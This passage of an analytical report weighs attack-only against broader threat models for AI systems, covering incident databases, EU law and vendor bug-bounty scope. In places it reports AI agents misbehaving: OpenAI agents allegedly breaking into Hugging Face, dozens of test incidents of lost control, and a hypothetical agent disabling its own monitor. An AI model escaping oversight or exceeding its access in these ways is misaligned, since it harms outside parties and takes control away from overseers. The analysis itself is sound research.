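The rule resembles the CVE Program's requirement that a vulnerability be exploitable, and it would make an attack-only scope much more reasonable. But it works only if whoever applies it can think of the attack. When the first widely available code models came out in 2021, an early assessment rated the risk that they would suggest malicious packages as low. Spracklen and colleagues point out that it didn't explicitly consider invented package names, either because nobody thought of that attack or because the danger seemed negligible. If specialists looking for such risks could overlook this one, a statistician with no security training probably would too.

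The necessary knowledge may also lie outside the organisation. Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, an earlier list of names that all five models had invented, and asked which ones an outsider could register. Socket ruled out six of the 18 npm names, four of them because another organisation controls their namespace. PyPI's team said its own rules left 41 of the disclosed names open to registration. A model developer couldn't have worked this out from the error rate. Churilov also found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, so the people with this knowledge can be hard to reach.

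A cautious version of the rule would produce many unnecessary referrals, but reviewing them needn't take long. Suppose a company finds 200 statistical errors a year, of which ten are exploitable. Its engineers refer nine of those ten, along with 38 of the 190 harmless ones. Only 19% of the 47 referrals are justified, which would be poor for an alarm that wakes somebody at night. But if a security specialist needs half an hour for each, reviewing them all takes less than 24 hours a year. The company still misses one exploitable error, so the specialist should also check a sample of the errors the engineers didn't refer.

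The answer can change after the review. An invented name is harmless until somebody registers it, and in Churilov's data, half of the registrations of names he had never published came more than 89 days after measurement began. A company should therefore ask the two questions again whenever it gives a model new data, new users or a new purpose.

The engineers who find the errors would have to apply the rule first, and a security specialist would check the doubtful cases. Both groups would need to agree beforehand on which losses matter, which is already the first step of joint analysis. The security team can ignore the canteen's forecast only after somebody has considered how an outsider might use it.

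## What incident records show about causes

Several organisations keep records of AI failures that might show how much of the harm from AI systems comes from attacks and how much from accidents, but their totals depend heavily on what people report and on what counts as an attack. The split matters because a team could reasonably leave other failures to reliability engineers if attacks caused nearly all the harm, whereas an attack-only threat model would miss a great deal if accidents caused most of it.

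### A count of 133 incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) tests a list of nine kinds of threat by sorting 133 incidents from the database into them, but it gives two incompatible accounts of the result.

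When describing the method, Huwyler says the incidents involved production systems from 2019 to 2025, and that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common failures. But the results cover 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and misuse is by far the largest group.

| Kind of threat | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
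| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six: poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, drift and theft of intellectual property | 9 | 7% |

Huwyler gives no figures for the last six kinds, so the nine incidents in the bottom row are the remainder. Biases account for at most nine incidents, so they can't be one of the two most common failures. The itemised count is better to use, and it also matches the paper's conclusion that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate.

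Huwyler also claims that academic research "often over-focuses on adversarial attacks". The paper counts incidents but doesn't measure how much research is about attacks. Whether the incidents support the claim depends on what counts as an attack. Doctored inputs and poisoned training data, which researchers have studied for years, can account for at most nine of the 133 incidents. But Huwyler's misuse category includes prompt injection, which is plainly an attack on an AI system. It also includes deepfakes, where the system does what its user wants, and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, which may involve no malice. Without a breakdown of the 81 misuse cases, readers can't tell how many were attacks on AI systems.

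Huwyler suggests that the counts for biases and drift are low because companies rarely disclose internal failures. This is plausible, but it applies equally to attacks. A company may never notice that someone has copied its model, and if it does, it has good reasons not to report it. If underreporting explains why so few biases are recorded, the small number of recorded adversarial attacks is weak evidence that researchers pay them too much attention.

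All 133 incidents fit into the taxonomy, which Huwyler presents as validation. But a category as broad as misuse makes it fairly easy to fit incidents in, and the paper doesn't report that a second person checked the results.

### Risks in documents and incidents in the news

A much larger collection, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), gathers 1,725 risks described in 74 documents. Of the 1,480 that could be classified by cause, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional. For most of the rest, the documents left the intent unclear.

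The even split is weak evidence of what happens in practice. A document that divides fraud into ten types adds ten intentional risks to the total, whether or not any of them ever occurs. Some of the documents draw on real events. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists one based on 499 generative AI incidents and another based on 135 chatbot incidents. But each category from such a document still counts once, however many incidents it covers. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture how likely or severe the risks are.

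Their definition of "intentional" is also wider than "attack", because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot expects the staff to lose their jobs, so that risk would be intentional even though there was no attack.

The AI Incident Database labels 560 incidents (about 57%) as unintentional, 416 (about 42%) as intentional and 12 (about 1%) as other. These labels cover fewer than 1,000 incidents, but the database had over 1,500 entries by July 2026.

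The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. It shows that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Huwyler's 61% for misuse in the second half of 2025 fits this trend but isn't independent evidence, because all three counts use the same database.

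As with Verizon's breach figures, accidents can make up a smaller share of incidents even as their number rises. If accidents rise from 60 to 90 a year while deliberate incidents rise from 40 to 160, the share of accidents drops from 60% to 36%.

The trend also supports an attack-only scope less than it appears to. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents, and fraud has grown steadily. A criminal who clones a voice to trick a bank's customer is using an AI system that works as designed. The makers of the voice generator should plan for this, but it has little to do with how a hospital should protect its X-ray model. For now, Bieringer and colleagues leave such offensive uses of AI out of their taxonomy of security incidents.

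### Which failures get recorded

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Six draw on media articles, and only one, with 32 entries, consists of anonymous reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a fake video of a politician than about an X-ray model that slowly becomes less accurate.

Some attacks leave nothing to report, such as membership inference, which may need only ordinary-looking queries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after a system is in use. Accidents can be equally hard to detect. For example, a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring model usually cannot tell that the model made a mistake.

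Differences in reporting rates can reverse which cause appears more common. Suppose there are 500 attacks and 500 accidents in a year. If 2% of the attacks and 10% of the accidents reach a database, it will contain 10 attacks and 50 accidents, and attacks will seem to cause about 17% of failures. If the rates are swapped, attacks will seem to cause about 83%. Nobody knows the real rates or which is higher.

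Other collections contain only attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a MITRE dataset, in which 54% targeted models, 35% data and 11% deployment. This breakdown could help a security team decide where to look first, but it can't show how common attacks are compared with accidents.

A study's results also depend on whether it counts incidents or reports about them. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident. Counting reports gives the most weight to the incidents the press covered most.

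### Which attacks practitioners' systems allow

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking about systems instead of incidents. From April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see or change in their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The table gives the share of participants whose systems allowed the access that each attack needs.

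| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it) with knowledge of the model | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Backdoor (planting a pattern in training data that later triggers a chosen output) | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion without access to the model | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
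| Copying a model through queries | The model's inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

These figures measure exposure, and a system can be exposed for years without anyone attacking it. They may also be too low, because about a quarter of participants skipped at least one question about access and the figures cover outsiders but not employees. Nearly half of participants said they adapted models made by someone else, so an attacker could reach their systems by tampering with the original model.

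Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they examined are relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. In 13 of 16 poisoning studies, for example, the attacker changed 10–30% of the training data. Participants more often took either a much larger share of their training data from public sources or none. Eight published evasion methods needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of participants set. Participants more commonly allowed fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

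Grosse and colleagues' criticism differs from Huwyler's and is better supported, because they compared published attacks with real systems. It implies that researchers should study more realistic attackers, which they could do without spending less time on attacks.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. AI agents that read emails and web pages accept text from almost anyone, so exposure through inputs has probably grown since 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

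### One event with two classifications

Better records would need a clear rule for what to include. Bieringer and colleagues developed their taxonomy through calls with twelve experts in fields such as AI red teaming and governance, and then several rounds of testing and feedback. It has separate forms for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one incident can involve several vulnerabilities, each of which can also lead to other incidents. The vulnerability form describes the model, where its data and code came from, and the possible attack. The incident form records who had access, which defences were in place, whether anyone caused the event on purpose, and what harm followed.

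Under the formal definition, an AI security incident must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. But Bieringer and colleagues set ethical incidents apart by the "absence of an attacker", and they want reporters to record malicious intent to confirm that an event is a security incident.

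In one sample answer for the form, a user didn't know that a system had no training on "Disease B", and the system gave a wrong output. Suppose this happens at a hospital and a patient misses treatment. The form counts a wrong result as a loss of integrity, and the patient has been harmed, so the event meets the formal definition of a security incident. But nobody caused it on purpose, so it isn't a security incident according to the question about intent.

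| Event | Meets the formal definition? | Did someone cause it on purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker alters a scan and the patient misses treatment | Yes | Yes |
| The model misreads a disease it never learned and the patient misses treatment | Yes | No |
| An attacker alters a scan, but a radiologist notices in time | No, because nobody comes to harm | Yes |

The formal definition leaves out an attack that nearly worked (last row), even though a security team would want to know about it. Because the definition includes some accidents and excludes some attacks, it doesn't match any of the three positions on scope.

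The taxonomy may still work well as a form. When three of its authors used it to describe five incidents, their answers had an average overlap of 0.71. Overlap is the number of answers two people share divided by the number of different answers they give between them, so two people who each give six answers and share five have an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71. The test was small, and people who helped write a form will probably use it more consistently than strangers would.

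According to Bieringer and colleagues, the European standards body ETSI chose the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. The first part of that standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a "basic bifurcation" between the information that people need for AI safety and for AI security. It sets out a plan for a common record for every kind of incident and a separate "Security Container", which is presumably where the taxonomy belongs. This resembles joint analysis, with a specialist addition for security.

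ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the common record. It can include hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm, so the attack that the radiologist caught could be recorded. Reporters must state how the AI system was related to the incident, but they can leave out whether anyone acted intentionally. One option for the required answer, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both a doctor who trusts a model too much and someone who abuses it. A complete record may therefore not show whether there was an attacker, which helps a hospital that doesn't know yet but makes attacks harder to count later.

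### Whether the cause is known in time

Incident databases record causes assigned after the event, but a hospital whose X-ray model starts making more mistakes has to decide within hours who should respond. A worn scanner, a bad update or an attacker could be causing the mistakes, and the first symptoms may be identical.

Suppose a hospital has 100 unexplained incidents a year, of which ten are attacks, and the person who assigns them to teams guesses the cause correctly 80% of the time. The security team gets eight attacks and 18 accidents, and the reliability team gets two attacks and 72 accidents. The reliability team might repair the damage from its two attacks without looking for the attacker, who could then do the same thing again. If both teams spent half an hour on every incident, each would use 50 hours a year, and they would be more likely to catch those two attacks.

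The first steps in responding to an incident rarely depend on its cause. The hospital can stop using the model, save the logs and warn the doctors. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents before it knew who had sent them. The EU's AI Act also allows for uncertainty by letting companies file an incomplete first report of a serious incident and complete it later.

Even after an investigation, an incident may have no single cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a method of accident analysis that separates an unsafe act, such as an error of skill, from the conditions that came before it. If a hospital engineer, tired after a long shift, leaves a database open and a thief copies it, the thief, the error and the long shift all contributed to the breach. The MIT tracker allows only one label for intent, which in this case would probably be "intentional". A reader who counted such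 labels might conclude that the hospital needed better defences against thieves, when shorter shifts might have helped just as much.

Many records contain no cause. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's fields for attacker intent and type of failure are optional and that people fill them in inconsistently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a separate scheme for classifying the technical causes of the same incidents. It lets annotators record how confident they are, which is useful when a news story is the only evidence.

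Language models can now do much of the work of classifying incidents. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers overlapped with people's by only about 0.55, but newer models do better. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final answer for each. All eight language models that classified the same incidents matched the final answers on causes more often than the two experts had first matched each other.

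That is good evidence that models can read incident reports consistently. But the experts had instructions to use only the reports, so neither they nor the models could correct a report that was wrong. If a newspaper wrongly blames hackers for a software bug, everyone who reads the article carefully will record an attack.

### Frequent failures and harmful ones

Even a perfect count of incidents by cause would leave out how much harm each incident did. Suppose a company has 90 unreliable outputs that cost $1,000 each and ten attacks that cost $50,000 each. Attacks make up 10% of the incidents but about 85% of the losses. With different costs, unreliable outputs could account for most of the losses instead.

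Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on how severe each one was. In the MIT pilot, the two experts' agreement on harm scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The MIT AI Risk Repository attributes the disagreements partly to incomplete reports. The pilot's ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to distrust any ranking of causes by harm that relies on public reports.

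The records include clear examples of failures without an attacker. Huwyler defines unreliable outputs as errors that occur without outside manipulation, so the 36 incidents in that group should all qualify. It is less clear how many of them belong in a security threat model. If a chatbot invents a court case, for example, that is a loss of integrity only under the broader ISO/IEC definition.

Knowing which missing control allowed each incident would be more useful for deciding scope. The form by Bieringer and colleagues records which security and fail-safe measures were in place, so a large set of completed forms could show how often the same missing control allowed both an attack and an accident. If this were common, teams that analysed attacks and accidents together would have a good chance of finding the missing control before an incident; otherwise, separate reviews would lose little.

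## How law and vulnerability reporting divide the work

A company that can't tell whether a failure was an attack may still have to decide which legal duty applies and where to report it. Some rules treat accidents and attacks the same way, while others require reports to different people or cover only one of the two. The same failure can therefore legally count as a breach but be rejected when someone submits it as a vulnerability report.

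### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, separates failures by cause (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit the system's vulnerabilities and change how it is used or what it produces. Paragraph 4 applies when an X-ray model misreads a scan because the scanner is worn, and paragraph 5 applies when someone has tampered with the scan.

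The paragraphs also suggest different remedies. Paragraph 4 mentions backups and fail-safe plans, and it requires makers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later inputs. Paragraph 5 calls for defenses against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

A manufacturer has to satisfy both paragraphs, so the Act doesn't support planning only for attacks. But it doesn't require one document to cover everything. A manufacturer could comply by using an attack-only threat model and a separate reliability analysis, provided that no risk is left out of both.

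Some cases might not fit clearly under either paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Paragraph 5 lists data poisoning, but an employee who poisons the training data isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party". An AI agent that switches off its own monitor isn't a third party at all. Its behaviour could count as a fault under paragraph 4, but the redundancy that paragraph suggests, such as a backup server, would be a poor remedy.

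### Difficulties with the wording

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue that the AI Act "artificially splits" a concept that EU law had already defined. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers anything that could harm computer systems or their users, intentionally or not. The AI Act puts unintentional causes under robustness and keeps only intentional ones under cybersecurity.

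A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof that an AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers that requirement. The certificate may also deal with accidents, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness. It is unclear how much of the work on accidents a manufacturer can reuse to show robustness under the AI Act.

The split is also fairly recent. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission's first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity in 2021. One recital in the Act, an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose, still puts it under technical robustness.

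The rules for general-purpose models are also inconsistent. Developers of the most powerful models must provide adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make those models robust against noisy or unfamiliar data. Yet the recital on their cybersecurity includes "accidental model leakage" among the dangers, so if an engineer publishes a model's parameters by mistake, the accident counts as a security problem under this part of the Act.

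Article 15 of the AI Act seems to set a higher standard for faults than for attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this may be because a manufacturer has more control over faults in its own system than over attackers. That explanation is reasonable, but the difference may be small in practice because the Act also lets manufacturers balance its requirements and accept some remaining risk.

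Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Read literally, this means a manufacturer must train staff to avoid mistakes but need not train them to recognise a criminal asking for their passwords. Leaving staff training out of a defence against attackers would still be odd, even though other EU laws require organisational security measures and the AI Act requires some from companies that use high-risk systems.

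Paragraph 5 lists "model flaws" last and doesn't define the term. Nolte and colleagues would limit it to flaws that someone can exploit. On their reading, it would cover overfitting that reveals whose records a model was trained on, but not a harmless error in a sales forecast.

The Act also lets manufacturers choose how to measure accuracy, which can hide a lack of robustness. Suppose an X-ray model reads 1,000 clean scans, of which 50 are abnormal. It catches 45 of the abnormal scans and gets 940 of the 950 normal ones right, so its accuracy is 98.5%. On noisy scans, it gets the same number of normal ones right but catches only 30 of the abnormal ones. Its accuracy falls only to 97%, but the share of abnormal scans it catches falls from 90% to 60%. A manufacturer that reports only accuracy could describe the model as robust.

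### Standards and dates

Technical standards are supposed to settle many of these questions. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has approved, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. Their work plan divides the subject as the Act does, with one document for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity. Without approved standards for both, a manufacturer must decide for itself how much resilience is enough.

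The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for postponing the rules. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation gave standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

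Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. This seems fair for Article 15, because a later deadline doesn't clarify what "model flaws" are.

### What recital 77 lets manufacturers reuse

Many high-risk systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Recital 77 of the AI Act says that a system that meets that law's essential requirements should count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too, to the extent that its declaration of conformity shows this. The system must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act makes this rule binding.

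Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act has to cover attacks such as data poisoning, and the company can use the result as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act. It must show separately that the software still ranks applicants accurately when a CV has an unusual layout. An attack-only threat model would help with the cybersecurity assessment but contribute very little to showing that the rankings are accurate.

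A wrong setting can be a cybersecurity problem or an accuracy problem. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have secure default settings, so a missing default password is a cybersecurity matter. If the company sets the score for rejecting applicants too high, the mistake concerns accuracy, and a cybersecurity declaration does not cover it.

The maker of a hospital's X-ray model can't use this shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. For other products, most of that law's requirements begin to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's date for hiring tools.

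### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

Software companies often publish rules on which weaknesses outsiders may report and how. A program that pays for useful reports is called a bug bounty. The reporting rules determine whether a report reaches people who can fix the problem, so they can matter more in daily work than a definition in a statute.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks explicitly. The table shows how often the policies treated each kind of problem as in scope.

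| Problem | In scope |
| --- | --- |
| Copying a model through queries | 90% |
| Doctored inputs | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 27% |
| Hallucination (a model presenting invented information as true) | 17% |

This order seems to reflect the companies' concern with familiar security losses, such as stolen data, more than with intent. Most policies reject jailbreaks, for example, even though they are deliberate. Piao and colleagues describe a view that would make such a loss the test in every case, so a command that leaks sensitive data would be a vulnerability however it works. They also found that most public incidents involving these vendors concerned harmful content, which the policies cover least well.

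OpenAI once excluded nearly all model behaviour from its bug bounty. In its July 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. People who found a hallucination or a jailbreak had to report it through a feedback form and got no payment.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second reporting route, a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if they show "plausible and material harm", and it doesn't always require an attacker. Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again. This comes close to joint analysis, but only for reports that meet one programme's rules.

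OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers is narrower. It excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through "dedicated channels" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI won't assign a number for "misconfigurations" and generally won't for faults on its own servers. It may still fix such a fault, but the fault won't appear in the CVE catalogue.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty covers infrastructure and code. It excludes "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations", for which Anthropic gives a separate email address. The company also has a Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

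| What somebody reports | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong answer | No CVE number; goes to a safety channel | Outside the main bounty; goes to a separate email address |
| A harmful action by an agent | Safety Bug Bounty, if the harm is plausible and material | Main bounty if the cause is a flaw in the code; otherwise the email address |
| A bad setting | No CVE number | Weak encryption settings count only with a working demonstration |

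A vendor can make users responsible for the risk of a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts all the agent's edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic says this isn't a vulnerability and that whoever turns on the mode is responsible for it. The CVE Program treats well-documented settings similarly, but a user's company would still want to include the danger in its own threat model.

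Google's bounty for AI products, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. An agent that acts against its user's wishes could easily count as an alignment issue. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", although the company still encourages people to report them. Microsoft's severity guide for AI bugs also treats harmful content separately, and as of December 2024 the company typically paid nothing for a prompt injection whose output only the attacker could see.

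These exclusions are sensible because a model may give millions of wrong answers a year, and a security team that had to investigate each one would have no time for problems such as stolen passwords. The exclusions are more harmful when a wrong output causes a security loss but the first person to read the report notices only the wrong output.

Rare accidents are also harder to report, because vendors want reports they can reproduce. OpenAI's safety programme requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, and Anthropic's bounty rejects reports without enough detail to repeat the problem. An attacker's method can often meet such a standard, but if an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a researcher would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Outside researchers can't realistically supply that proof, so a company would have to look for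 such mistakes in its own logs.

### One customer's file in another customer's inbox

Suppose a European bank uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. Maria asks for a copy of her loan application. Nobody has tampered with the agent, but it attaches Tom's application by mistake, and Maria can now read his address, salary and debts.

This is a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which expressly covers accidental breaches of security that lead to unauthorised disclosure. The bank must record the breach and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to Tom is high, the bank must tell him too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. More small leaks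 would then be recorded only in the bank's own files.

The AI Act is less clear. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, and an agent that only answers emails probably isn't one. An agent that also assesses whether Tom can repay a loan would be. A serious incident can be a death, major damage or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, so Tom's case might qualify, but the Act doesn't specify whether a single misdirected file is enough. The duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules on standalone high-risk systems begin to apply.

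Banks report computer incidents under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. DORA covers unplanned events that harm the confidentiality of data, so the bank should record the misdirected file. The bank has to tell its regulator only if the incident is "major". One test is whether it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 clients. One file is far below that, and the incident probably wouldn't meet enough of the other tests.

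Under DORA, the answer could change if a thief had obtained the same file by breaking into the bank's systems. The detailed rules generally treat a successful, malicious break-in that may lead to data losses as major, even if it affects few clients. Tom's loss is the same in both cases, but the regulator is much more likely to hear about the thief. This difference makes sense because a thief who took one file may come back for the rest. An agent that made the mistake once may also repeat it, and DORA partly allows for that because repeated incidents with the same cause can count together.

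If a hospital had made the mistake with a patient's file, NIS2 would apply instead. This EU directive covers essential services such as healthcare, and it defines an incident by its effect on systems and data. The hospital must report an incident that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to people. Exposing one file might meet that threshold if it revealed, for example, that a patient has HIV. In its first warning, due within 24 hours, the hospital must state, where relevant, whether it suspects a malicious act, but it must report qualifying incidents even if they were accidental.

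| Rule | Does the agent's mistake count? | Would a thief change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Yes, as a personal data breach | No, though the risk to Tom may be higher |
| AI Act | Unclear, and only if the system is high-risk | The definition doesn't depend on intent |
| DORA, for a bank | Yes, but probably not as a major incident | Yes, a break-in would probably be major |
| NIS2, for a hospital | Yes, but reportable only if the possible harm is serious | Only if the theft could do more harm |
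| CVE catalogue | Probably not | Only if the thief exploited a flaw in a product |
| Vendor's vulnerability programme | Perhaps, as a safety report | Acceptance is more likely if others can repeat the attack |

Whether the error gets a catalogue entry depends on why the agent chose the wrong file. If the model confused two names, there may be no discrete flaw to list. If the bank gave the agent access to every customer's file, that is the bank's misconfiguration and doesn't belong in the catalogue. But if the vendor's software mixes up attachments whenever two customers write at the same moment, other banks that run the software would need to know, and the flaw could well deserve a catalogue number.

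Maria could also report the mistake to the company that made the agent. If the agent is an OpenAI product, the Safety Bug Bounty might accept her report, since the leak of a salary and debts is fairly clearly a material harm. The main bounty at Anthropic would require a flaw in the company's code, and Maria has no way to find one. In either case, her only evidence is one email, and she can't show how to make the agent repeat the mistake.

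The bank may therefore comply with every rule while the shared cause goes unrecorded. Its GDPR record must describe the facts, the effects and the remedy, but it needn't identify the model or explain why the model failed. The GDPR also requires a supplier that processes data for the bank to tell the bank about breaches, but it doesn't require the bank to tell the supplier. If 200 banks use the same agent and each has two such leaks a year, there are 400 leaks with one cause, but each bank sees only two, which look like clerical errors.

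A near miss is even less likely to be recorded. If a clerk notices Tom's file in the draft and removes it, nobody has disclosed anything, so there is no breach to record under the GDPR. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. The bank would learn more if it kept one log of wrong attachments, sent or unsent, and allowed the cause to be left blank until somebody knows it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

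The law can also hold a company responsible for its safeguards without first deciding whether its AI system attacked anyone. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

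The complaint relies on two general areas of state law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while the public nuisance rules concern interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. None of these allegations requires that anyone at OpenAI intended to harm Hugging Face.

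According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers are right, outsiders had no way to check whether the rest were minor.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

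The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It is a weaker answer on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have planned for a danger that every major lab has identified. But knowing that agents sometimes misbehave doesn't mean that OpenAI could have predicted this break-in. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that particular warnings pointed to particular safeguards that OpenAI failed to add.

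Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalties would be $400,000 for 80 incidents, which is trivial for OpenAI, but $5 billion for a million misled users.

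The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, and the allegations have not yet been tested there. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer isn't due before mid-December 2026.
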